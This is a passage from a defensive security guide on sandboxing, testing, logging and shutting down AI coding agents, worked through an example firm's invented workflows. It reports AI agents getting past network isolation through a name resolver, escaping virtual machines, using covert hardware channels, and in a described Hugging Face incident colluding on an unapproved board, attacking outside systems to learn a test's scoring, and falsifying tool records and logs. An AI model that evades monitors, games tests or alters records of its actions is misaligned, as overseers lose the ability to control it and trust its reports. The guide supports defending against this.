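A transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) applies this idea from databases to an agent's commands. Yan's program runs harmless commands directly and refuses those on a list of destructive ones. It copies the project folder before running any other command, then restores the copy if the command fails or deletes the copy if the command succeeds.

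In Yan's own test, the program intercepted every high-risk command and restored the folder after every failure, with 20 attempts in each category. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the high-risk commands were already on the program's list. Zhong and colleagues found such lists unreliable because an agent can delete a file in many ways and a list may cover only some of them.

Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but the paper's timings for installing a package are 4.69 seconds without the program and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of about 39%. Most of the extra time went on copying a 250 MB folder, so a larger project would take longer. Success or failure is also a crude test of whether to keep a change, because a malicious script that runs without an error counts as a success and the program keeps everything the script did.

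Zhong and colleagues leave that decision to the user. Their Linux file system, YoloFS, stores an agent's changes separately but presents the files to the agent as if the changes had taken effect. The real files, and any host programs that read them, are unaffected until the user accepts the changes, which the agent cannot do itself. YoloFS also saves a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of changed files, so the agent can return to an earlier state.

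The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as a code formatter, secretly deleted or overwrote files. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the damage as normal, but the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 simple file tasks, the agent succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it (99% and 98%), and the average number of interruptions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. Reading and writing were within about 2% of normal speed. The 11 projects had at most 41 lines of code each, so both the agent and the user would find a harmful change harder to notice in a real project.

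Git, which many developers rely on to undo mistakes, doesn't track files outside the repository or those it has been told to ignore, and an agent with write access can delete the repository's history. An agent's own undo command may cover even less. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent, OpenDev, whose undo log records only changes made through its own file tools. Its developers added Git snapshots to record changes made by shell commands.

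No form of rollback can retrieve data that has left the machine. As Yan puts it, an HTTP request cannot be "un-sent". If a script uploads a password and then crashes, rollback can restore every file on the laptop, but the attacker still has the password. Leaks of secrets made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified.

Yan suggests compensating actions for changes in outside systems, such as shutting down a cloud server that the agent had started. This works only when another action can reverse the change. The firm can replace a stolen password, which makes the attacker's copy useless, but it cannot undo the leak of a customer list. It therefore has to stop such data from leaving, by keeping secrets out of the sandbox and limiting the sandbox's network access.

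## Testing the sandbox

The example firm has chosen boundaries, network rules and controls on shared files. The team can test a limit by running sandboxed code that attempts a forbidden action, then comparing the outcome with its prediction.

### Turning each limit into a test

A good test does no damage if the limit fails, and the team writes down the expected result beforehand. The table gives five tests for workflow C, with invented details.

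| Claimed limit | Test | Expected result | Check that the test itself works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code cannot read the application server's files | Open a dummy file on that server that contains a unique marker | "No such file" | The application server's own account can read the marker |
| The code can contact only the order service | Send a marker to a test server that the firm owns, by name and by address; look up a name in a domain that the firm owns | No entry in the logs of the test server or the domain's name server | The same requests from a machine with internet access appear in both logs |
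| The code can use at most 1 GB of memory | Take up memory in small steps to 1.2 GB, then stop | The program ends at about 1 GB, and neighbouring jobs carry on | The program reaches 1.2 GB on an unrestricted machine |
| The order-service token expires after 2 minutes | Request a dummy customer's orders with a token that is 3 minutes old | The order service refuses | A fresh token works |
| Nothing survives a session | Leave a marked file and a background process in one session, then look for both in later ones | Neither is there | A second command in the first session finds both |

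The script never holds the order-service token, so the team has to run the token test from the broker.

The last column is there because a test can pass for the wrong reason. If the test server is down, a script will fail to reach it even from a completely open sandbox, and the team will record a pass.

The team should judge the network test by the server's log rather than the script's error message, since a request can arrive even if the script never gets a reply. Red Hat (2026) used this method to test defences for agents on Kubernetes. It ran a small web server in the same namespace (a named section of a cluster) as the agent and logged every POST request the server received. A server inside the cluster suits workflow E, where the code's nearest targets are internal services, but the firm also needs one on the public internet.

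The exact error matters too. In workflow C, "permission denied" would stop the script just as "no such file" does, but it would suggest that somebody has shared the server's folder and that only permissions protect the file. The team should count any unexpected result as a failure until somebody can explain it.

### Testing the sandbox that is in use

A test should take the same route as a real job, because a laboratory copy may have a newer kernel, a different image or a firewall rule that nobody applied to the real system. On Kubernetes, the difference can be a single missing RuntimeClass line. In workflow C, the application server starts the sandbox as usual, and the test script runs in place of the model's code.

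An engineer should write that script, because a model might refuse to write code that opens a password file, leaving the sandbox untested. The team can test the whole workflow separately, including the model. One of Red Hat's tests started from a Git patch that added a harmless health check to a web application, with the attack in the commit message. If nothing leaks in such a test, the sandbox may have blocked the attack, or the model may have ignored the instruction on that run.

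The team should repeat the scripted tests after every change to the image, kernel, network policy or product version. A daily run would also catch changes that nobody announced.

### Configuration checks, scripted tests and specialists

A configuration check reads the settings. For workflow E, it could confirm that every pod that runs generated code names the required RuntimeClass and has a memory limit. The check takes seconds, covers every sandbox and reliably finds missing settings, but it cannot show that the product enforces a setting. Amazon's Code Interpreter, for example, was configured to have no network access, but its sandbox still allowed outbound DNS lookups.

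A scripted test would have caught that if somebody had thought to include a lookup. A scripted test shows that a particular action failed on one server under its configuration at the time. It provides no evidence about actions that aren't in the script.

In adversarial testing, specialists look for any way past the sandbox's limits and change their approach when one fails. If they get through, the firm has found a flaw. How much it can conclude from their failure depends on their skill, time and access, so their report should describe all three. OpenAI reports that in 2025, specialists from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its ChatGPT Agent product and found flaws that OpenAI's engineers at first thought nobody could exploit. The specialists combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. Scripted tests of each flaw alone would probably have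 missed the combined attack.

The three methods also differ in cost. The firm can check the configuration each time a sandbox starts and run the scripts daily, but it can probably afford specialists only before a workflow first handles strangers' files, and again after a major change such as a new type of boundary.

### Safe test conditions

Tests should use only dummy secrets, and accounts that are separate from the firm's real ones and hold no real data, so that a successful attack gains nothing. Tests of resource limits should go slightly over the limit and stop. If workflow C allows 50 processes, the script can try to start 60, on a server that isn't running customers' jobs. Starting processes in an endless loop would be no better as a test and could bring down the server if the limit failed. The firm should get the provider's permission before testing a hosted sandbox.

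Nobody knows in advance what specialists will try, so they need more separation and should work on an isolated copy of the sandbox. The team can compare the copy's configuration with the real sandbox's field by field and run the harmless scripts in both. This reduces the risk of testing a copy that behaves differently from the real sandbox.

The team must confirm that the network is blocked before adversarial testing starts. OpenAI reports that its models reached the public internet during hacking exercises that Irregular, an outside testing company, had meant to isolate from it. The team should run the network test from the exact place where the specialists or their agents will start, and leave the listener on until they finish.

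### The agent sandbox taxonomy

A sandbox's tests can all pass without covering a whole kind of protection. The agent sandbox taxonomy, a public scoring scheme from March 2026, helps a team notice such gaps. It divides a sandbox into seven layers of defence and scores each one separately for strength and granularity. Its creator, georgebuilds, introduces the original version, a GitHub project, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*.

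| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | Open internet access |
| 1 | The code can ignore or bypass the limit | A proxy setting that programs are merely asked to follow |
| 2 | A separate program enforces the limit, and an operator can change it | A proxy that receives all traffic automatically |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can weaken it during the session | Landlock |
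| 4 | The protected thing does not exist inside the sandbox | No network device |

Granularity runs from 0 to 3. A score of 0 means no control, 1 means an on-off switch, 2 means a list of permitted or forbidden items, and 3 means rules that depend on the content of each request, such as permitting GET but not DELETE. A rating of 2.3 means strength 2 and granularity 3.

Workflow E shows the effect of adding up the scores. The table compares the workflow the firm built with an alternative design. The details of both are invented, and the scores follow the project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*.

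| Layer | Workflow E as built | Score | Alternative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolation from the host | Hardened container | 2.1 | The same | 2.1 |
| 2. Resource limits | Limits that the host's kernel enforces | 3.2 | The same | 3.2 |
| 3. Files | Access only to the session's folder | 2.2 | The same | 2.2 |
| 4. Network | No rules | 0.0 | A proxy that the code cannot bypass, with rules for each request | 2.3 |
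| 5. Credentials | A broker outside the container | 4.3 | Only approved secrets in environment variables | 2.2 |
| 6. Actions | A policy program in front of the main records system | 2.3 | The same | 2.3 |
| 7. Logs | Every command and tool call | 2.2 | The same | 2.2 |
| Total strength | | 15 of 28 | | 15 of 28 |

The totals are equal, but the first design has no network layer. Its broker keeps the key to the records system away from the code, but the code could still request data from an old reporting service in the same cluster if that service required no password.

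The guide uses fixed thresholds to turn the scores into ratings for seven threats. For example, it counts data theft as addressed only if the file, network and credential layers each have a strength of at least 2. By these rules, workflow E as built addresses two of the seven threats (lasting changes that outlive the sandbox, and exhaustion of the host's resources) and partly addresses the other five. The alternative addresses six and partly addresses escape from the sandbox.

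These ratings are better than a total, but they can still be too generous. The first design is rated "partial" for preventing movement to other systems, even though it has no network rules, because using a container is enough for half the credit. The team should read the seven individual scores, starting with any zeros.

The scores also involve judgement. One part of the guide gives a container with a system call filter a strength of 3, while another reserves 3 for gVisor, microVMs and their equivalents. The table uses 2 because the guide's rule is to choose the lower score when in doubt. If the score were 3, workflow E would count as fully protected against escape.

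A score describes the type of mechanism and cannot show whether it has a bug. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder, tries to score the sandbox from July's Hugging Face incident using public information. The agents got through the network layer even though it appears to deserve a 2, which meets the threshold. OpenAI had not published enough detail to score most layers with confidence. The piece also notes that almost all the taxonomy's scores for 26 products came from documentation, not hands-on tests.

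The taxonomy's rule for combining two products is to take the higher strength at each layer. This works only if both products cover the same code, including any MCP servers.

The project's ast-probe program runs tests inside a sandbox and calculates the scores from the results. It is designed to be harmless. For instance, it checks whether it could change a file by opening the file for writing and closing it without writing anything. The firm cannot rely on ast-probe alone for workflow E, because the program's network tests contact only well-known public addresses and could miss the reporting service. It also cannot detect logging that happens outside the sandbox. ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* is another tool for testing AI sandboxes.

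### What 300 clean runs establish

Some failures happen only occasionally. For example, a service that keeps a pool of sandboxes might sometimes give a new user one that it has not cleaned properly, so the team has to repeat the test for leftover data.

Suppose it runs the test 300 times and never finds the marker. If p is the chance that a single run fails and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

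(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

When every run is clean, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Thirty clean runs give a limit of roughly 10%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. Three hundred are not especially reassuring, because the failure rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 20 failures a day if workflow C handles 2,000 requests a day (an invented figure).

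The runs may also be less independent than they look. Suppose the firm has 40 servers, two of which are misconfigured, and all 300 runs happen on the same ten servers, picked at random. The chance that neither misconfigured server is among the ten is (30 × 29) / (40 × 39), or about 56%. When a limit behaves the same way every time on a given server, one run on each of the 40 servers is more informative than 300 runs on one of them.

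The 1% limit applies only to the action tested, so it is little help against an attacker who adapts. Such an attacker can look for a different action that works, then use it every time. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) describes an agent doing this in OpenAI's own training environment on 20 September. The agent tried to reach search engines directly and failed. It then discovered that the environment's name resolver forwarded lookups to the outside, and used those lookups to send questions to a public chatbot. Three hundred tests of direct web connections could all have passed that morning, and the 1% limit would have been correct for those connections but would not have covered the name resolver.

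A greater variety of tests might have helped, though more repetitions would not have. When specialists or a real incident reveal a new route, the team should add it to the scripts so that a later change cannot reopen it unnoticed.

### Poor configuration and flaws in hardened products

The TechRadar piece argues that escapes distract from the real problem, which is that so many sandboxes are badly built. Coder sells development environments, so it has an interest in this view, but good evidence supports it. The September incident began with a misconfigured name resolver. According to georgebuilds, the most common arrangement is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, which lets an attacker steal data without escaping. The Stack similarly criticises OpenAI's engineers for putting great effort into microVMs before the Hugging Face incident while giving too little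 attention to a weak connection across the sandbox's perimeter.

However, that connection failed because of a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, which checking the settings would not have revealed. The Vercel and Docker flaws also affected customers who had configured their sandboxes as instructed.

The strongest evidence that configuration alone is not to blame comes from tests described in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October 2026). OpenAI had teams of agents, running on some of its most capable models, attack copies of its research infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) reports that the agents had source code, configuration details and descriptions of possible weaknesses, and used hundreds of billions of tokens.

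The agents escaped from virtual machines, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI has since disclosed and fixed flaws in several virtual machine products. The agents also found vulnerabilities in almost all of the few services OpenAI had kept connected for purposes such as logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. But OpenAI says in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) that they found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. Most of this is OpenAI's own account, and outside evaluators have not verified all the repairs.

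The tests also showed that agents in separate sandboxes could communicate through shared hardware, so workloads that must never exchange data should run on different physical machines.

Few firms will face an attacker with OpenAI's source code and computing budget. An ordinary attacker is more likely to try an open network or a readable key. Both are easy to find and fix, so the example firm should deal with configuration first. Good configuration also limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents would have gained much less from the flaw in the package service if the service had had no internet access.

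The firm should then test what happens when one layer fails. OpenAI did this by giving some agents full control of a host machine and checking whether they could still reach the internet. For workflow E, the firm can build an isolated copy of the cluster with dummy data and start a tester on one of its servers, outside any container. If the old reporting service answers the tester's requests, the firm should put a password on it before paying for a stronger sandbox.

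## Logging actions and stopping an agent

If the old reporting service in workflow E answers a request from a real agent instead of a tester, the firm has to find out which run sent the request and what else that run did, and it may have to stop the agent. A run is everything an agent does for one request, up to the final reply. Investigators can only use what the firm's systems recorded at the time, so the team has to decide in advance which events to log.

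### The events to record

| Event | What to record | Which system records it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The person, schedule or other agent that started the run | The system that received the request |
| Configuration | The version of the agent's approved configuration record | The controlling program |
| Inputs | A reference to each file or message, and its hash | The controlling program |
| Tool calls | The tool, a reference to its parameters, the start and end times, and whether it succeeded | The controlling program |
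| Generated code | The hash of the exact code, and where the firm keeps a copy | The controlling program |
| Sandbox | The sandbox's identifier and the hash of its image | The program that starts sandboxes |
| Network | Destination, method, path, size, and whether the proxy allowed the request | The proxy |
| Credential use | The credential's name and scope, and where the broker sent it | The broker |
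| File changes | The path, and the file's hash before and after | The host |
| Approvals | Who approved what, identified by hash, and when | The approval system |
| End | The reason, and anything still running | The program that starts sandboxes |

Each system should number its events, so that a missing number reveals a gap. The model may write several versions of a script during one run, and recording a separate hash for each lets investigators work out which version did what. Systems should also log each use of a credential as its own event, because a network log may not show it. With the Docker flaw, for example, the log showed an ordinary connection and no sign that Docker had added a key.

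The systems should record refused actions too. A refused connection did no harm, but it may be the first evidence that the code was hostile.

### Joining records with one run identifier

No single system records the whole run. The proxy records which sandbox tried to connect and where, while the application server records who asked for the chart. The firm can join these records by giving each run an identifier when it starts. The log below shows one invented run in workflow C.

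```
10:02:00  application server   run 8841: start, sales manager, configuration 3f2a…
10:02:01  controlling program  run 8841: input file 5521, hash b81c…
10:02:09  controlling program  run 8841: Python tool, code hash c40e…
10:02:09  sandbox launcher     run 8841: new sandbox sb-77
10:02:11  proxy                sb-77: GET /v1/orders, allowed
10:02:11  broker               sb-77: order-service token, one customer, read
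10:02:12  proxy                sb-77: connection to 203.0.113.9, refused
10:02:15  application server   run 8841: chart collected, hash 19d0…
```

An investigator can trace the refused connection to sandbox sb-77, then to run 8841, and then to the code with hash c40e…. If the code contains the forbidden address, the investigator can search input file 5521 for it and may find it in a customer's comment.

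The proxy and broker record the sandbox's identifier because they can independently verify which sandbox a connection came from. If they copied a run identifier from the request, malicious code could supply another run's identifier.

When an agent calls an MCP server, the request has to include the identifier. The Model Context Protocol's convention is to put standard tracing fields such as `traceparent` in the request's metadata. If a server ignores these fields, its records are no longer linked to the agent's. The same problem is likely on the vendors' platforms in workflow D, where the team may have to match records by time, account and customer. Such matches are weaker evidence and require the systems' clocks to agree.

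### The state of OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for software monitoring, is developing common names for these records. It represents a run as a trace, a tree of timed steps called spans. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a trace from VS Code Copilot, with a span for the agent at the top and a span below it for each model call and tool call. Codex and Claude Code can also export data through OpenTelemetry, though Claude Code's traces were still in beta in May 2026.

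OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the conversation, the model, and the agent's identifier and version. Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, uses the conversation identifier to group the records of each conversation. A conversation can include several requests, however, so the firm still needs an identifier for each run. The agent conventions also lack fields for the code hash, the sandbox and approvals, so the firm needs to add its own.

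These conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry labels them "Development", and Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. One change replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the old name would miss newer records. In May, OpenTelemetry created a separate repository for the AI conventions. According to TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure software, this repository had no official release by 21 August. The example firm should use the existing names where they fit, but record the version of the conventions with each event and keep its own list of required fields.

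Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces, which is enough for measuring speed. A security log must include every run, so the team should check that sampling is off for these events.

### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

Code that can write to a log file may be able to delete records of its own actions, and logs inside a disposable sandbox are lost when the sandbox is deleted. The systems outside the sandbox should therefore send their events to a separate log service that lets them add entries but not change or delete any. The agent's credentials shouldn't work on that service.

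Agents have already tried to falsify records. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts from July's Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 7% of the transcripts contained false tool records, such as one showing a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases METR saw were small tests. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that agents changed some action logs they could reach. The investigators did not see any agent edit the source records from which OpenAI produced the transcripts.

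A log kept outside the sandbox can still contain false information if it copies what the sandbox reports. The controlling program can record which command it sent, but the result comes from inside the sandbox. The host and the proxy can record file changes and connections directly, so investigators should prefer those records where they conflict with the sandbox's reports.

The agent's own account is even weaker evidence. A statement such as "I only read the order file" is also model output, so it may be wrong or result from an injected instruction. Investigators can use it to decide where to look, but they should check each claim against the systems' records.

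### Limiting personal data and secrets

Logging every prompt, file and result in full would make investigations easier, but it would also put customers' orders and employees' conversations in one place. According to OpenTelemetry's guide, AI monitoring data by default contains model names, token counts and durations but no prompts or tool arguments. This protects privacy, but an investigator could see that an agent used the shell for two seconds without being able to see which command it ran.

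For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the log, so that the firm can restrict access to the content more tightly. The April 2026 version had no common format for such references, so different products may write them differently.

The firm should also do the following:

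- Remove passwords, tokens and request headers before writing an event. Commands and web addresses can contain secrets too.
- Keep content for a shorter time than the events, for example 60 days and one year (invented periods).
- Record who opens the stored content and why.
- Suspend deletion for every run connected with an incident.

The retention period limits how late the firm can discover a problem and still investigate it fully. After 60 days, the firm could use a script's hash to confirm that a copy found elsewhere is the same, but it could not recover the script from the hash.

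### When an agent uses an employee's credentials

Suppose a salesperson's agent in workflow D uses her login, and the sales system's log shows that her account exported 4,000 customer records at 14:10. She was signed in and the agent was running at the time. The log doesn't show which of them exported the records, because both use the same login.

Other records may help show whether the employee or the agent made the export. If the vendor's log shows that the agent called the export tool at 14:10, the agent probably made it. An export from the vendor's server address also suggests the agent, since the salesperson was working on her laptop. But an agent running on the laptop would share her address. If the platform doesn't log every tool call, a missing agent record is only weak evidence that the employee made the export. If the case is unclear, the investigators should write "employee or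 agent" rather than blame the employee based on the account name.

Each agent needs its own account, because better logging cannot fully solve this problem. The log should also name the person the agent acted for. Agents that share a credential are just as hard to tell apart. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used one shared login for an internal package service. Agents compromised the service in late June, and OpenAI removed the login from new workloads in early July, after discovering the break-in.

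### The stopping procedure

Closing an agent's window is not enough to stop it, because a schedule can restart it and its access tokens may still work elsewhere. The table applies the procedure to workflow B.

| Step | In workflow B | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suspend scheduling | Switch off the trigger for failing tests, queued jobs and automatic retries | A deliberate test failure starts no job |
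| 2. End processes | Stop the controlling program and pause the job's virtual machine | No process from the run is active |
| 3. Revoke tokens | Cancel the pipeline token, the model key and any token that can renew them | Each service refuses the old token |
| 4. Block egress | Close all network access from the machine | The proxy log shows no new connections |
| 5. Preserve evidence | Copy the machine's disk and memory and the logs to storage the agent cannot reach | The hashes of the copies match |
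| 6. Look for what the agent started | Search for new jobs, machines, accounts, tokens and other agents | Somebody can explain every new item |

If data is leaving the firm, the responder should block the network first. Two people can carry out several steps at once. Otherwise this order works well, because a running agent could request a new token after someone revoked the old one.

Steps 2 and 5 can conflict. Ending a process erases its memory, which may hold the only copy of a malicious program, so pausing the virtual machine is better if the product allows it. Workflows B and C also delete their sandboxes automatically after each job. The firm therefore needs a switch that suspends deletion, and the responder should use it at step 1.

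In step 6, the team can use the run identifier to find any agent that the first agent called through the firm's systems. They can't use it to find a scheduled task that malicious code created directly on a server, so they should also compare each system the agent could reach with its state before the run.

Workflow B can start at any hour, and its owner may be asleep. The person on call needs permission to stop it without asking the owner, written instructions for doing so, and an account that the agent cannot disable.

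### Access that continues after revocation

Suppose an agent obtains a token that lasts 60 minutes, and an administrator revokes the agent's access at minute 10. The identity provider issues no more tokens. But the service that receives the token checks only its signature and expiry time, and nobody can cancel a token once it exists. If the agent obtained the token just before the revocation, the last possible use is

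10 + 60 = minute 70

An agent that received its only token at minute 0 would lose access at minute 60. Hostile code is likely to renew its token early, so the team should plan for access to last until minute 70.

| Arrangement | Last possible use after revocation at minute 10 |
|---|---|
| The code holds a 60-minute token that nobody can cancel | Minute 70 |
| The code holds a 5-minute token that nobody can cancel | Minute 15 |
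| The service asks the identity provider about the token at every request | Minute 10 |
| A broker holds the token, and the administrator also cuts off the sandbox at the broker | Minute 10 |

Five-minute tokens require 12 renewals an hour instead of one, and a short failure of the identity provider would interrupt every agent. If the service checks each request with the provider, it depends on the provider all the time. The broker seems the best choice where the firm already has one, because the code holds no token it could use elsewhere.

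The agent's access may last beyond minute 70 if the service doesn't check the expiry time at every request. Some services check a token once and then keep a session open, and a job that the agent has already submitted may run later under the service's own account. The responder has to close these sessions and cancel these jobs separately.

### How many organisations can do this

In October, Gravitee (2026) surveyed 600 senior technology leaders in the United States and 300 in the United Kingdom. Only one in eight said their organisation could fully reconstruct what an agent did 30 days earlier, and only 17% gave each agent its own identity. Only 6% could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. Yet 58% had already had to revoke an agent's access during a live incident, so at least 52% had faced such an incident but could not revoke access within an hour.

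Gravitee sells software for managing agents, so it benefits from low figures. The respondents were also judging their own organisations, and they may have interpreted "fully reconstruct" differently. The share who felt "very prepared" for an agent incident fell from 47% to 29% in six months, while the share of agents under monitoring barely changed (56% to 57%). Answers about readiness may therefore reflect respondents' mood as much as their controls.

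The one-hour threshold is also harder to meet than it sounds. In the token example, an administrator who acts immediately still needs the full hour, so any delay pushes the total past the threshold.

The example firm can test its readiness in an afternoon. It can try to fill in every row of the event table for a run from 30 days ago, then revoke a dummy agent's access and time how long its token keeps working.

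### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking abilities, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

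According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
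| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports scanning of the internal network. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 5 July | After a package service fails, responders find that somebody has gained administrator access to it. They take it offline, preserve its storage and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
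| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. In early July, its responders repaired the package service, but its incident leaders did not yet understand why the message board mattered. The tests resumed two days after the break-in was discovered, and the agents were on the public internet a day later.

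OpenAI identified its agents partly by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and had seen the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server. The companies shared no run identifier, so they could connect their evidence only because both had kept these details.

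The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, an agent created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later. They also removed 22 other administrator accounts, ended six groups of containers that the agents had started, and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all workloads with this family of models were shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

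OpenAI has since given on-call teams 30 minutes to investigate a serious alert. If they cannot establish in that time that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim already knowing the details of the incident.

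METR's figures for the scale are more independent evidence, though OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They did not examine OpenAI's detection or response, so that part of the account comes from OpenAI.

I think the example firm should adopt the 30-minute rule for workflow B, where a false alarm only delays a repair. Pausing workflow C would interrupt customers, so the firm could first stop only the affected run and its sandbox. It could then pause the whole workflow if a second run shows the same behaviour or if nobody explains the behaviour within 30 minutes.

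## Carrying out the security review

The person on call can stop workflow B within 30 minutes only if somebody with authority over the workflow has agreed to this in advance. The firm should settle such questions in a security review. Reviewers compare what a workflow can do with what the firm is willing to allow, and named people decide what to do about the differences. The reviewers draw mostly on the configuration records, execution paths, test results and logs.

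### The order of the review

| Stage | What it produces | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope and authority | A list of the systems under review, and written permission to test and stop them | The executive responsible for the business process |
| 2. Architecture diagram | A drawing of the components, data flows and credentials | The workflow's owner draws it, and the lead reviewer checks it against the records and logs |
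| 3. Trust boundaries | Marks on the drawing where the level of trust changes | The lead reviewer |
| 4. Threat scenarios | Short descriptions of how harm could happen | The lead reviewer, after hearing the builder and the owner of the data |
| 5. Required controls | At least one control for each scenario | The head of security |
| 6. Evidence | Test results and settings, with dates | A tester who did not build the workflow |
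| 7. Findings | Weaknesses, each with a severity | The lead reviewer; the builder may correct facts |
| 8. Repair | A change and a deadline | The workflow's owner chooses the repair, and the tester confirms that it works |
| 9. Remaining risk | A signed acceptance with an expiry date, or a decision to stop the workflow | The executive whose department would bear the loss |

The diagram for workflow B can be very simple:

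```
outside contributor
   |    [1] proposed change
repository
   |    [2] code and the text of the failing test
build server  --- [3] prompts and replies ---  model service
   |    [4] patch
person who reviews the patch
```

The numbers mark trust boundaries, where data passes between people or systems that the firm trusts to different degrees. The drawing shows no boundary inside the build server, which is already a finding because the controlling program holds a key there and the test command runs code that a model wrote.

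A threat scenario should be specific enough to test. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which reviewers can use as prompts. For boundary 2, they might write: "An outside contributor with no login and no knowledge of the pipeline's settings wants a cloud password. They hide an instruction in a failing test, and the agent writes code that looks for passwords and sends them out." Some scenarios need no attacker. For instance, the agent might delete a folder of test data to make a test pass.

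Before the tester collects evidence, the head of security should decide which controls to require. Otherwise, the head of security may be tempted to require only the controls the firm already has.

### Why the builder should not be the only reviewer

The builder has to take part because they know the workflow best. But builders tend to test the routes they designed, and the dangerous routes are often unintended. In Semantic Kernel, a developer had accidentally labelled a file-copying function as a tool, and would probably have left it out of a list of tools written from memory. The builder may also have promised a launch date that a severe finding would delay.

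The joint guidance from six government agencies, described below, recommends regular third-party reviews of systems with high privileges. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends independent external auditors, though mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. A firm of 600 people can't hire specialists for every workflow, but it could have an engineer from another team lead most reviews and pay outsiders to review workflows B and C, where strangers can influence the code.

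### Joint guidance from six agencies

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance it wrote with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* groups the risks into five categories and gives an example of each.

| Category | The agencies' example | A similar risk at the example firm |
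|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool and inherits a purchasing agent's power to change contracts and approve payments | An agent in workflow D has all of a salesperson's permissions |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions that it checked only at start-up, and an attacker moves from it to billing | Generated code in workflow B runs beside the pipeline's passwords |
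| Behaviour | A patching agent deletes firewall logs because a user without the right to ask adds this to a request | A coding agent in workflow A deletes files to make a build succeed |
| Structure | Agents accept each other's false outputs, and one of them selects a malicious tool | An agent in workflow E reads text that an agent in workflow D wrote |
| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment, and nobody can tell which one caused an error | The salesperson and her agent share a login |

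The categories are useful for checking a list of threat scenarios, because a technical team will probably think of privilege and configuration first and may leave out accountability.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Workflows C and D handle customers' files and records, so a firm that followed this advice literally would have to switch both off. The advice is cautious partly because the agencies are also writing for government and critical infrastructure. It works better for an ordinary firm as a default than as a ban, with an executive able to approve exceptions by giving written reasons.

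### NIST's unfinished control overlays

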